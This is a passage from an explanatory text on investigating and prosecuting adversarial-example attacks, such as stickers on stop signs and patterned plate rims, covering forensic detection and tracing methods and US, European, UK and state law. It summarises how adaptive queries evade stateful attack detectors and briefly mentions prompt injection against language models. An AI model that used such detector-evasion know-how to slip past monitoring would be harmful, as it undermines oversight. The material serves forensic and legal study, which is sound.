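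Attackers can learn from the detector's reactions how different their queries must be to avoid being flagged. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested an adaptive attack that does this. It succeeded 77.63% of the time against Blacklight and 87.72% against a similar detector called PIHA. The paper's method links each new query to the most similar earlier ones and examines the resulting network. An attack's queries spread out as it tests directions, then advance towards the point where the answer changes, while ordinary queries form no such pattern. This method reduced the attack's success rate to 4.08%, with a false alarm rate of 0.04%. A service that receives a million queries a day would still have about 400 false alarms daily.

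Fixed cameras create another problem because they send nearly identical pictures all day. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) therefore also check whether the scores depend on one another over time, as they do when an attacker chooses each query in response to the last answer. Their method found all the attack sequences in some tests, with a false alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for earlier systems. The researchers expect the scores of ordinary surveillance pictures to be independent over time, which seems optimistic for a doorway where the light changes gradually.

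A suspicious run of queries may indicate that someone was looking for an adversarial example, but it does not show that they found or used one. The absence of such a run does not rule out the offence, because an offender can spread the queries over several accounts or avoid querying the target at all.

### The suspect's equipment

A search of the suspect's computers, phones and printers may turn up the pattern, drafts of it, or the signs of white-box and black-box preparation described earlier. The most useful find is a series of files, dated before the incident, that links a particular model to the exact pattern on the object.

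Matching a model file to the product can be difficult. A hash identifies an exact copy, but converting the model for use in training software changes the hash. Rawat and colleagues ran two standard forensic file-similarity programs on saved models and found no similarity, which they considered a limitation of the programs. *DeepTracer* (2025) proposes a watermark, a set of unusual inputs to which the maker's model gives prearranged answers, so that the maker can recognise a stolen copy. Baggili and Behzadan warn that others may tamper with or forge watermarks.

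The pattern itself may help identify the surrogate model. *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (2023) explores methods for inferring a model's properties from perturbations computed on it. In a transfer attack, these would be properties of the surrogate, not of the model in the victim's device. A match with a public model on the suspect's computer would support the case, but thousands of other people may have downloaded the same model.

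### Tracing a pattern to one copy of the model

If every customer receives a slightly different copy of the model, a manufacturer may be able to identify which copy an offender used. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) suggests that the seller keep a record of each copy's characteristics. *Sitatapatra* (2019) calls this "traitor tracing", a term from cryptography, and reports that larger, coarser perturbations were easier to trace. It also raises doubts about how well the approach would work with many copies.

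Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, consider a buyer who uses their own car to compute a pattern and then defaces a road sign to trick other cars. The manufacturer adds a small extra network, called a tracer, to each copy of the main model. The tracer is deliberately sensitive to small changes, so an attack tends to exploit it and pick up features unique to that copy. After an incident, the manufacturer gives the altered image to every tracer and calculates

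*Dᵢ* = (score for the wrong label) − (score for the correct label)

for each copy *i*. The copy with the largest *Dᵢ* is the likely source.

With two copies, the method identified the right one in 64.2% to 99.7% of trials, depending on the model, images and attack. For road signs, the range was 86.3% to 99.6%. Guessing would be right half the time, and tracers without the special training were right only 54% to 62% of the time. Accuracy fell as the number of copies rose, but with ten copies it stayed above 90% in two of three tests.

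These averages include many patterns that would not have harmed anyone else. In one test of 1,000 patterns with an overall accuracy of 99.3%, only seven also fooled the second copy, and the method traced none of them correctly. With a different attack, 141 patterns fooled the second copy, and the method traced 138 of them correctly. In a case with a real victim, an investigator needs the accuracy for patterns that worked on another device.

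The calculation always produces a largest value, so the method will match the attack to some customer's copy even if the offender used a surrogate model that is not on the manufacturer's list. The experiments used digital images, so they do not show that the traces survive printing, weather and being photographed. Even a correct match identifies only a device, which its owner may have sold or lent to someone else.

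*Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* (Cheng, Min and colleagues, 2023) presents a watermark for the same purpose, including a version that does not require the original image. None of these methods can distinguish between customers if the manufacturer shipped them all the same file.

### Estimating the damage

Rawat and colleagues propose *backward elimination* for finding adversarial examples and assessing the damage. The examiner removes one training sample, retrains the model, counts its errors, puts the sample back and repeats the process with the next. If *E*(*k*) is the number of errors made by the model trained without sample *k*, the most suspicious sample is

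*k*\* = arg min *E*(*k*)

The method identifies the training sample whose removal leaves the fewest errors. It assumes that somebody has already put the adversarial examples into the training data, and that the examiner has this data and knows how to train the model. Rawat and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of computation makes the method hard to use in practice. With 50,000 training pictures and one hour per training run, the search would take more than five years on one computer.

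This search can help with poisoning but not with a stickered sign, whose picture is normally not in the training data. Some sample will always have the lowest *E*(*k*), so an examiner might report an unrelated picture as the cause.

The damage from adversarial misclassification depends on how many devices sensed the object and what they did next. Suppose 4,000 cars passed a stickered sign and 5% of them, or 200, had the susceptible model version. If tests suggest that the pattern works 80% of the time, about 160 of those cars probably misread the sign. The investigator then has to find out how many of the 160 cars or their drivers acted on the error. Traffic counts may include the same car several times, and an accident near the sign may have had another cause.

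### Proving intent

A model can misclassify a pattern that nobody designed to fool it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore include in their list of possible causes the null hypothesis that the system worked as built and produced a harmful result without an attack. The investigator should try to disprove that explanation before looking for an offender.

To judge whether stickers on a sign were arranged to mislead a model, investigators can test random arrangements of stickers with the same sizes and colours. If only three of 1,000 arrangements cause the same error, an accidental effect looks unlikely. However, at that rate, a city with 2,000 defaced signs could be expected to have about six that mislead the model by accident. The test is much more persuasive if investigators had a separate reason to suspect the sign than if they found it by searching for signs that cars misread.

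A pattern that works from many angles or produces one useful wrong answer is stronger evidence of design, but it does not identify the designer or prove what the person who put it up knew. Someone may have bought a sticker as a joke, or a researcher may have lost a test object. Messages about the expected effect, repeated trials near similar devices and a benefit from the particular error are better evidence of purpose than the pattern's mathematical properties.

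### Reproducing the result in court

Baggili and Behzadan recommend that AI forensics meet the *Daubert* criteria, which US federal courts use to assess expert evidence. The criteria are whether a method has been tested, has a known error rate, has been peer reviewed and published, and is generally accepted by the relevant scientists. A replay is easy to explain in these terms, and the examiner can measure its error rate on the product in question. Detectors and tracing methods have published error rates, but mostly for research models and digital images. Staeves and colleagues add that methods for explaining a model's decisions have not been evaluated for forensic use, and are hard to defend in court because their uncertainty has not been measured.

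Rawat and colleagues warn that a court might dismiss evidence about an AI system if the examiner cannot reproduce what happened. They trained malware classifiers on ten random selections of the same data and got a different accuracy each time. This is a serious objection to evidence that depends on retraining a model, but a weaker one to replaying a stored picture on the original model file, which will usually give the same or nearly the same scores. The examiner can run the replay 100 times and report any variation.

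The court also needs to know that the examiner tested the right model. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a forensic system with separate laboratory and formal modes. In formal mode, every result comes from a certified model whose hash the system has checked. The paper also reports that the tool classified a real attack as harmless when the evidence contained only a few of the 78 measurements its reference model uses. An examiner who uses AI to detect an adversarial example should therefore test the detector on material from the same kind of device and give the court those results along with the finding.

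## Deciding which law applies

Computer crime laws mostly punish unauthorized access to computers and damage to data or systems. A person who puts a sticker on a stop sign to fool a self-driving car may do neither, since the sticker doesn't alter the car or its software. If someone dies in the resulting crash, few people would doubt that the offender has committed a serious crime, but it may not be a computer crime.

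A prosecutor can therefore argue that computer crime law covers the deception of a model, or charge the result or the physical act, such as fraud, endangering traffic or tampering with a sign. The second option is usually easier because it does not depend on how a court understands machine learning. Courts have ruled on some of the elements involved, but much of the writing on the first option is scholars' arguments about hypothetical cases.

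### Tricking and hacking under US law

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, contains two relevant offences. The *access offence* covers someone who enters a computer without authorisation, or goes beyond the access they have, and obtains information. The *transmission offence* covers someone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes damage to a protected computer without authorisation. Almost any device with a chip and some link to interstate commerce is a protected computer, and courts have included mobile phones.

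Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, applied this statute to several invented cases. Three of the five authors had worked on the stop-sign stickers, and the essay assumes for the sake of argument that such attacks work outside the laboratory. Three of its cases involve an altered input:

- The founder of a driverless car company learns how to deface a stop sign so that a car speeds up. He grounds his own fleet and defaces signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars misses a stop sign, and somebody is injured.
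- A shoplifter wears make-up that leads a shop's face recognition to identify her as someone else, although staff and customers see her as she is.
- A violent man buys a local television advertisement and hides a sound in it. The sound makes his former partner's voice assistant publish her location.

Calo and colleagues see an argument for applying the transmission offence to all three. The hidden sound is arguably a command to the victim's device, and the defaced sign arguably transmits information to the car. Both lead to physical danger, which is a ground for liability under the statute. If the founder had caused the same crash by breaking into the car's software, the CFAA would almost certainly apply.

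They think the opposite case is perhaps equally strong. None of the offenders gets around a security measure or breaks terms of service. The voice assistant receives the sound through its microphone, which is there to receive commands. Calling a small change in the visible world a transmission of code also seems a stretch. Finally, the damage may be to a person rather than the computer.

Each side can find support in earlier decisions. The first three columns below follow the account by Calo and colleagues, and the last is only an argument that a lawyer might base on the decision.

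| Case | What the defendant did | What the court held | Possible use in a sticker case |
|---|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Mitra* | Jammed a police and emergency dispatch system by radio | A radio signal can be a transmission | Light from a sign could count as one too |
| *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* | Organised swarms of calls and emails to a business | Reducing the ability to use data or a system is damage | A car that misreads signs is less usable |
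| *United States v. Kane* | Won at video poker by pressing buttons in an order that exposed a flaw | No CFAA liability, because the player circumvented no security | A sticker bypasses no security either |

None of these cases concerned a trained model. In the first two, the defendants kept people from using a system, whereas a car that misreads a sign continues to operate. *Kane* looks closer to the sticker attack because the player gave the machine inputs it accepted and got a result its maker did not want. However, the decision is unpublished, which limits its value as precedent, and nobody's safety was at stake. Calo and colleagues observe that courts tend to read the statute more broadly when public safety is involved.

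### The cost of a wrong reading

The shoplifter example shows why a broad reading of the CFAA is risky. A judge may find it natural to convict the founder, but the same reasoning would make it hard to acquit someone who alters their appearance to mislead a camera. Physical harm does not reliably distinguish the two cases, since a tricked car may hurt nobody. For some government computers, the statute does not even require the usual minimum of $5,000 in harm. After a conviction for defacing a stop sign, a prosecutor could argue that a traveller who wears make-up to avoid recognition at an airport has also broken the CFAA.

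The statute also punishes attempts. It is unclear whether someone who wears such make-up all day attempts an offence against every camera they pass, or whether someone who defaces a sign attempts one against every car, including those with a human driver.

Calo and colleagues also worry that the CFAA could deter research. It has no exception for people who test systems for dangerous flaws, and companies can sue under it as well as prosecutors bringing charges. A researcher may drop a project because of the threat of a lawsuit, even if the company would probably lose.

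Reading the CFAA too narrowly could also leave dangerous conduct outside the main hacking statute, and manufacturers might conclude that they have no duty to protect products against deception. The essay recommends clarifying the CFAA to limit prosecutors' discretion, exempting research into the resilience of AI, and giving companies incentives to build products that are harder to trick.

### What the Supreme Court changed

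The most important later decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a police database for a number plate in return for money. He used his own valid login, but department policy allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of the access offence.

The Court ruled that he had not broken that law. A person exceeds authorised access only by entering an area of the computer that is off limits to them, such as a file or database. Someone who is allowed to open a file does not commit the offence by opening it for a bad reason. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". The decision settled a disagreement among the federal appeals courts. According to the American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, three had held that breaking an employer's policy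 was not enough for liability, and three had held that it could be.

The access offence is therefore a very poor fit for adversarial misclassification. The person with the sticker doesn't enter any part of the car's computer or obtain any information from it.

The ruling matters less directly for the transmission offence, because Van Buren was not charged with it. The statute defines damage as an impairment to "the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system, or information". The U.S. Supreme Court observed that this definition focuses on technological harms, such as the corruption of files. A prosecutor could still argue that a false entry in a car's memory of road signs impairs the integrity of information. The defence would answer that nobody corrupted anything and that the program processed the picture as it was trained to. The defence's argument seems stronger after *Van Buren*,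 but the Court did not decide the point.

SC Media's *Hacking laws are a round hole for machine learning's square peg* summarises a talk at that summer's Black Hat conference by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft, the lawyers Kendra Albert and Jonathon Penney, and the security writer Bruce Schneier. They argued that only poisoning would cause damage as the CFAA defines it. They found it unclear whether copying a model or its training data through permitted queries would cross the access threshold. Evasion, such as putting tape on a stop sign, would neither cause such damage nor cross that threshold. Albert said that such attacks were "much more like playing Go Fish" than like hacking a computer.

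This conclusion is firmer than the one Calo and colleagues reached three years earlier. But it is still the speakers' interpretation of the statute, and a court might try harder to apply the statute if a pedestrian had been injured.

The speakers also suggested contract, copyright and trade secret law. Contract law might apply to any kind of attack if the user has accepted suitable terms. Copyright law forbids circumventing digital protections, and reverse engineering a model may infringe trade secrets. These laws fit the preparation for an attack better than the attack itself. Someone who breaks the encryption on a purchased door lock to extract its model may face a copyright or trade secret claim, and someone who sends a recognition service thousands of queries may breach its terms. But a stranger who wears patterned glasses to fool another person's lock usually hasn't accepted any terms.

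An investigator should therefore ask which law applies to each stage separately. The CFAA might cover an intrusion to steal the model file even if it does not cover the later use of the pattern. An offender who prepared the pattern on a public model, however, may have done nothing unlawful until they stuck it on a sign.

Later work has turned to language models. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, by Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney, examines different types of prompt injection under the same statute. Whether the statute applies will also be a question for robots and cars that obey printed text. A prosecutor could more easily describe a sign they obey as a "command" than a sticker that only changes the label a classifier assigns.

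### The Convention on Cybercrime

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, opened for signature in Budapest in 2001, is the main international treaty in this field. It requires the states that join to create certain offences in their own law, and more than 125 states have adopted laws broadly in line with it. Because the treaty does not itself create criminal liability, a prosecutor has to charge the national offence, which may be wider or narrower than the one the treaty describes.

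The definitions are easy to apply. A computer system is any device that processes data automatically under a program, which includes a car, phone or camera with a trained model. An illegal access charge fails for the same reason as in the United States. Four other offences need closer analysis.

*Data interference* means damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing computer data without right. The Council of Europe's explanatory report defines alteration as "the modification of existing data". An offender who puts stickers on a sign has not modified existing data, because the picture of the sign does not exist until the device's camera takes it.

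*System interference* means seriously hindering a computer system by, among other things, inputting data. This fits better because it covers input and because the treaty's explanatory report describes the text as neutral, so that it can protect all kinds of functions. A prosecutor would have to persuade the court that showing something to a camera counts as inputting data. The hindrance must also be serious, and the offender must intend it to be. The drafters had in mind viruses and floods of messages that stop or slow a system. Each state sets its own threshold for seriousness, and one might accept a single misread sign if it made a car dangerous.

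*Computer-related forgery* means creating inauthentic data, by input or alteration, so that somebody will treat it as authentic for legal purposes. National laws differ on what "authentic" means. At a minimum, it refers to who issued the data, regardless of whether the content is true. If a patterned rim makes a toll camera record the wrong number, the record is false but still comes from the camera. It would be a forgery only in a state whose law also requires the content to be genuine.

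*Computer-related fraud* means causing another person to lose property by inputting or altering data, or by interfering with a system, in order to make a dishonest gain. The explanatory report mentions cases "where incorrect data is fed into the computer". This describes the dishonest doctor who sends an insurer an altered photograph of a harmless mole.

The table applies the four offences to three of the scenarios. The entries are interpretations of the treaty and its explanatory report, not court decisions.

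| Offence | Stickered stop sign | Patterned rim at a toll gate | Altered photograph sent to an insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data interference | Weak | Weak | Possible, if the doctor had no right to alter the stored image |
| System interference | Possible, if the court accepts the sticker as input and the error as serious | Doubtful, because one missed plate barely hinders the system | Weak, because the system keeps working |
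| Forgery | Weak, because nobody uses the car's reading for legal purposes | Possible in states that require genuine content | Possible, because the insurer relies on the image as a medical record |
| Fraud | Weak, unless the offender seeks an economic gain | Possible, if an unpaid toll counts as a loss of property | Strong |

The Convention also requires states to punish people who make, sell or possess a device or program designed primarily for committing the access, interception or interference offences, if they intend it to be used that way. Software for computing perturbations would normally fall outside this rule, since developers use it to test and train models. A file sold with instructions for making cars miss stop signs could more plausibly fall within it, but only if misleading the cars would itself be system interference.

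Even where none of these offences fits, investigators can use the treaty's procedural powers, which cover electronic evidence of any criminal offence. Authorities can order a company to preserve stored data for up to 90 days, and a state may allow them to renew the order. Police investigating a defaced sign as ordinary criminal damage could therefore order a manufacturer to keep a car's pictures and logs.

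### A national example: the United Kingdom

Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is broader than the US access offence in that it does not require the offender to get into the computer. It punishes an unauthorised act "in relation to a computer" if the person knows that the act is unauthorised and either intends to impair the computer's operation or is reckless about whether the act will impair it.

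An English court considered the limits of permission in *DPP v Lennon* (2006), under an earlier version of this section. A teenager had sent about five million emails to a former employer and argued that anyone with an email address agrees to receive emails. The court held that this implied consent did not cover messages sent to disrupt the system. By analogy, a car's owner agrees that its camera may photograph whatever is beside the road, but arguably not a pattern put there to mislead it. This would extend the decision, because the emails were sent to the computer itself, while a sign is physically separate from the car. A court would have to decide whether putting a sticker on a sign is an act in relation to the cars that later pass it.

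A prosecutor might never need to raise that question. Under section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988, which applies in England and Wales, it is an offence to interfere with traffic signs intentionally and without lawful authority if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person, even if nobody is hurt. A few stickers on a legible sign may not look dangerous to an ordinary person, but the Act also takes into account what the accused is shown to have known. Messages in which the accused discusses the pattern's effect on cars could therefore establish that the danger was obvious.

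The Fraud Act 2006 also covers false representations made to machines. Submitting one to a device designed to respond to communications can count as fraud, even if no human sees it. The prosecution must still prove dishonesty and an intention to gain or to cause loss, but it does not have to show that a person believed the lie.

### Charging the result or the object

Most of the invented cases look simpler under ordinary criminal law. The founder who defaced the signs injured somebody through a deliberate, dangerous act and also damaged public property. The shoplifter committed theft, and her make-up may show that she planned it, but the prosecution does not have to prove that the camera misidentified her. The man with the television advertisement could be charged with stalking or harassment.

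Charges of this kind also require less technical proof. To convict someone of defacing a sign, the prosecution must show that they put the sticker there. A charge of causing a crash also requires proof that the sticker caused the error and that the error caused the crash, which is difficult to establish through replay and re-enactment. If the reconstruction is weak, investigators may still have a good case for the lesser offence.

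However, the lesser offence may not reflect the danger. A fine for vandalism seems too little for someone who tried unsuccessfully to stop cars from recognising a junction. Laws on attempts and on endangering traffic may fill part of that gap. The gap is larger when people alter only what is their own and commit no other offence, for example by wearing make-up in the street to evade facial recognition. In such cases the legislature has to decide whether evading an AI system should itself be an offence.

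### Number plates in Florida and Texas

Legislatures have already made that decision for number plates, but their laws are worded differently. Whether a patterned rim that leaves the plate fully visible is legal depends on the wording.

The Florida Legislature's *CS/CS/HB 253* (2025), in force since 1 October 2025, made obscuring a licence plate a criminal misdemeanour instead of a traffic infraction. According to WDBO's *Most license plate frames are now illegal in Florida under new law*, a driver who knowingly obscures a plate faces up to 60 days in jail or a $500 fine. The statute forbids attaching material "onto or around" a plate that interferes with the plate's legibility or detectability, or with the ability to record any detail on it.

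The act also created offences for a *license plate obscuring device*, which it defines as a manual, electronic or mechanical device designed or adapted for purposes that include interfering with a plate's detectability or with recording its main features. The penalties rise with the person's role:

| Conduct | Offence in Florida |
|---|---|
| Attaching material that interferes with the plate | Second-degree misdemeanour |
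| Buying or possessing an obscuring device | Second-degree misdemeanour |
| Making, selling or distributing one | First-degree misdemeanour |
| Using one to help commit a crime or to avoid detection or arrest for it | Third-degree felony |

A computed rim closely fits the words "around" and "detectability", but the defence could dispute the rest. The camera records a clear picture and only the software misreads it, so a court would have to decide whether the rim interferes with recording or only with interpretation. It is also debatable whether a sheet of printed paper is a "device". One of the rims tested by Kalidasu and Ganapathy helped the reader under flash at night, so the same rim might break the law only during the day.

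Kalidasu and Ganapathy designed their rim to be legal in Texas and mounted it behind the plate so that it covered nothing. The Texas statute forbids an unauthorised "sticker, decal, emblem, or other insignia" that makes the plate harder to read, and another part of it forbids a "coating, covering, or protective substance". They argue that the rim is none of these, and cite *United States v. Granado*, which held that a plate frame is not an insignia in this sense. They distinguish *United States v. Trevino* and *State of Texas v. Johnson*, which held that a frame can be illegal if it covers part of the text.

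That last argument leaves out part of the provision. As amended by the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2195*, in force since September 2023, the provision covers a plate that has "a coating, covering, protective substance, or other material" that distorts its "angular visibility or detectability". A prosecutor could argue that the rim is "other material" and that making a plate harder for software to find distorts its detectability. Counsel Stack's *Wrong, Fictitious, Altered, or Obscured License Plate* (2026) lists no later amendment, so this wording still has to be addressed.

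The researchers could answer that the Texas provision concerns a plate that *has* the material, and that a poster between the plate and the car is arguably not part of the plate. Florida's law closes this gap with the word "around". Courts may also read "other material" in light of the preceding words, which all describe things on the plate's surface. It is therefore an open question whether the rim is legal in Texas. The decisions that Kalidasu and Ganapathy cite concern ordinary frames, and none approved a pattern designed to defeat a plate reader.

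In Texas, the maximum fine for distorting a plate's detectability is normally $200, which might not deter a driver with a lot to hide. In Florida, a driver who uses an obscuring device to escape arrest commits a felony. It is unclear whether either state's plate law would cover a pattern over the whole car, like the one on the Toyota tested against Flock's cameras, because most of the pattern is not near the plate.

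### Uses that the law may want to leave alone

A ban on deceiving AI would apply to people whom many legislators do not want to punish. Researchers have to build working attacks to test whether products are safe, and some of the evidence about real cars exists only because they did. Protesters may hide their faces because they fear reprisals. Other people do not want a shop or a city to keep a record of where they go.

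The Convention partly protects researchers. Its interference offences apply only to acts "without right", and the explanatory report says that testing authorised by a system's owner or operator is done with right. This protects a laboratory hired by the manufacturer. It helps an independent researcher less if the product runs on the manufacturer's server, because the manufacturer may refuse permission. Researchers who test their own car on private land, with their own signs, face much less legal risk than those who put stickers on a public road.

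In the United States, the Department of Justice told its prosecutors in May 2022 not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. That policy does not bind the states or stop companies from suing. Legal risk remains a concern, and Siva Kumar and colleagues open their paper on prompt injection with an appeal by 23 AI experts for legal protection of good-faith testing.

Florida's device law has no exception for research, so a university team there that made and kept a patterned rim would have to argue that the rim was not a device, or that its purpose was not to obscure a plate on the road.

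Privacy campaigners object to the law for a different reason. Ban the Cams' *Florida Criminalizes License Plate Obscuring, Expanding the State's Surveillance Grid* (2025) argues that the law's main effect is to guarantee surveillance companies such as Flock Safety a clear view of every car. Lawmakers reply that the law will improve road safety and accountability.

The lawmakers' reply is stronger for number plates than for faces. Plates exist to identify cars, and drivers accept the duty to display them as a condition of using the road. If a rim around the plate makes a plate reader record somebody else's number, an innocent driver may be fined. People have no similar duty to make their faces readable to a camera. Calo and colleagues suspect that most people would see avoiding face recognition as a reasonable way to protect privacy, though the researchers accept that the police may want it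 to be a crime.

The privacy objection still applies to plates, because a law written when police officers read plates by eye now supports the automatic recording of everyone's movements. That is a good reason to limit how long operators keep the records and who may search them, but a weaker reason to let individual drivers opt out, since those with the most to gain include drivers fleeing the scene of a crash.

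A legislature can define an offence by purpose instead of technique. Florida does this in its most serious offence, which requires that the person use the device to help commit a crime or escape its consequences. Applied to face recognition, the same approach would leave make-up legal and allow a heavier sentence for a burglar who used it to get past a camera. Proving purpose is harder than proving that somebody wore a pattern, but requiring prosecutors to do so protects protesters and researchers.

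### What the law asks of manufacturers

Criminal law deals with offenders after the event. A product's maker largely determines whether a few stickers can mislead it, but the CFAA does not make anyone liable for designing or making a vulnerable product.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, has brought cases against companies whose poor security exposed personal information, treating this as an unfair or deceptive practice. Calo and colleagues suggest that the FTC could treat inadequate resilience to known adversarial techniques as a separate kind of unfairness. Courts could then keep a narrow definition of hacking for criminal cases while regulators held manufacturers to a broader standard of safety. The proposal doesn't settle how easy a product must be to trick before its maker has acted unfairly. It is easier to call a carmaker's conduct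 unfair if a stranger can mislead the car with shop-bought tape than if an attacker needs the system's parameters and months of preparation.

The EU's AI Act is more explicit, and its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including "adversarial examples or model evasion", which the article lists separately from data poisoning. It does not require a product to resist every such attack, which no manufacturer could promise. Engineers would benefit from keeping records of which attacks the company tested, including physical and adaptive ones, and why it accepted the remaining risk.

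Article 15 covers fewer end devices than its wording suggests. A camera system that identifies people at a distance is generally high-risk. A phone that only checks whether its user is the owner generally is not, because the Act excludes systems whose sole purpose is to verify a claimed identity. Cars mostly fall under separate EU rules on vehicle approval, and Article 15 does not apply to them directly. The Act instead requires the European Commission to take the article's requirements into account when it makes new rules for vehicles.

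The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the starting date for the listed high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Anyone relying on Article 15 therefore has to check which version was in force when the manufacturer put the product on the market and which category the product belongs to.
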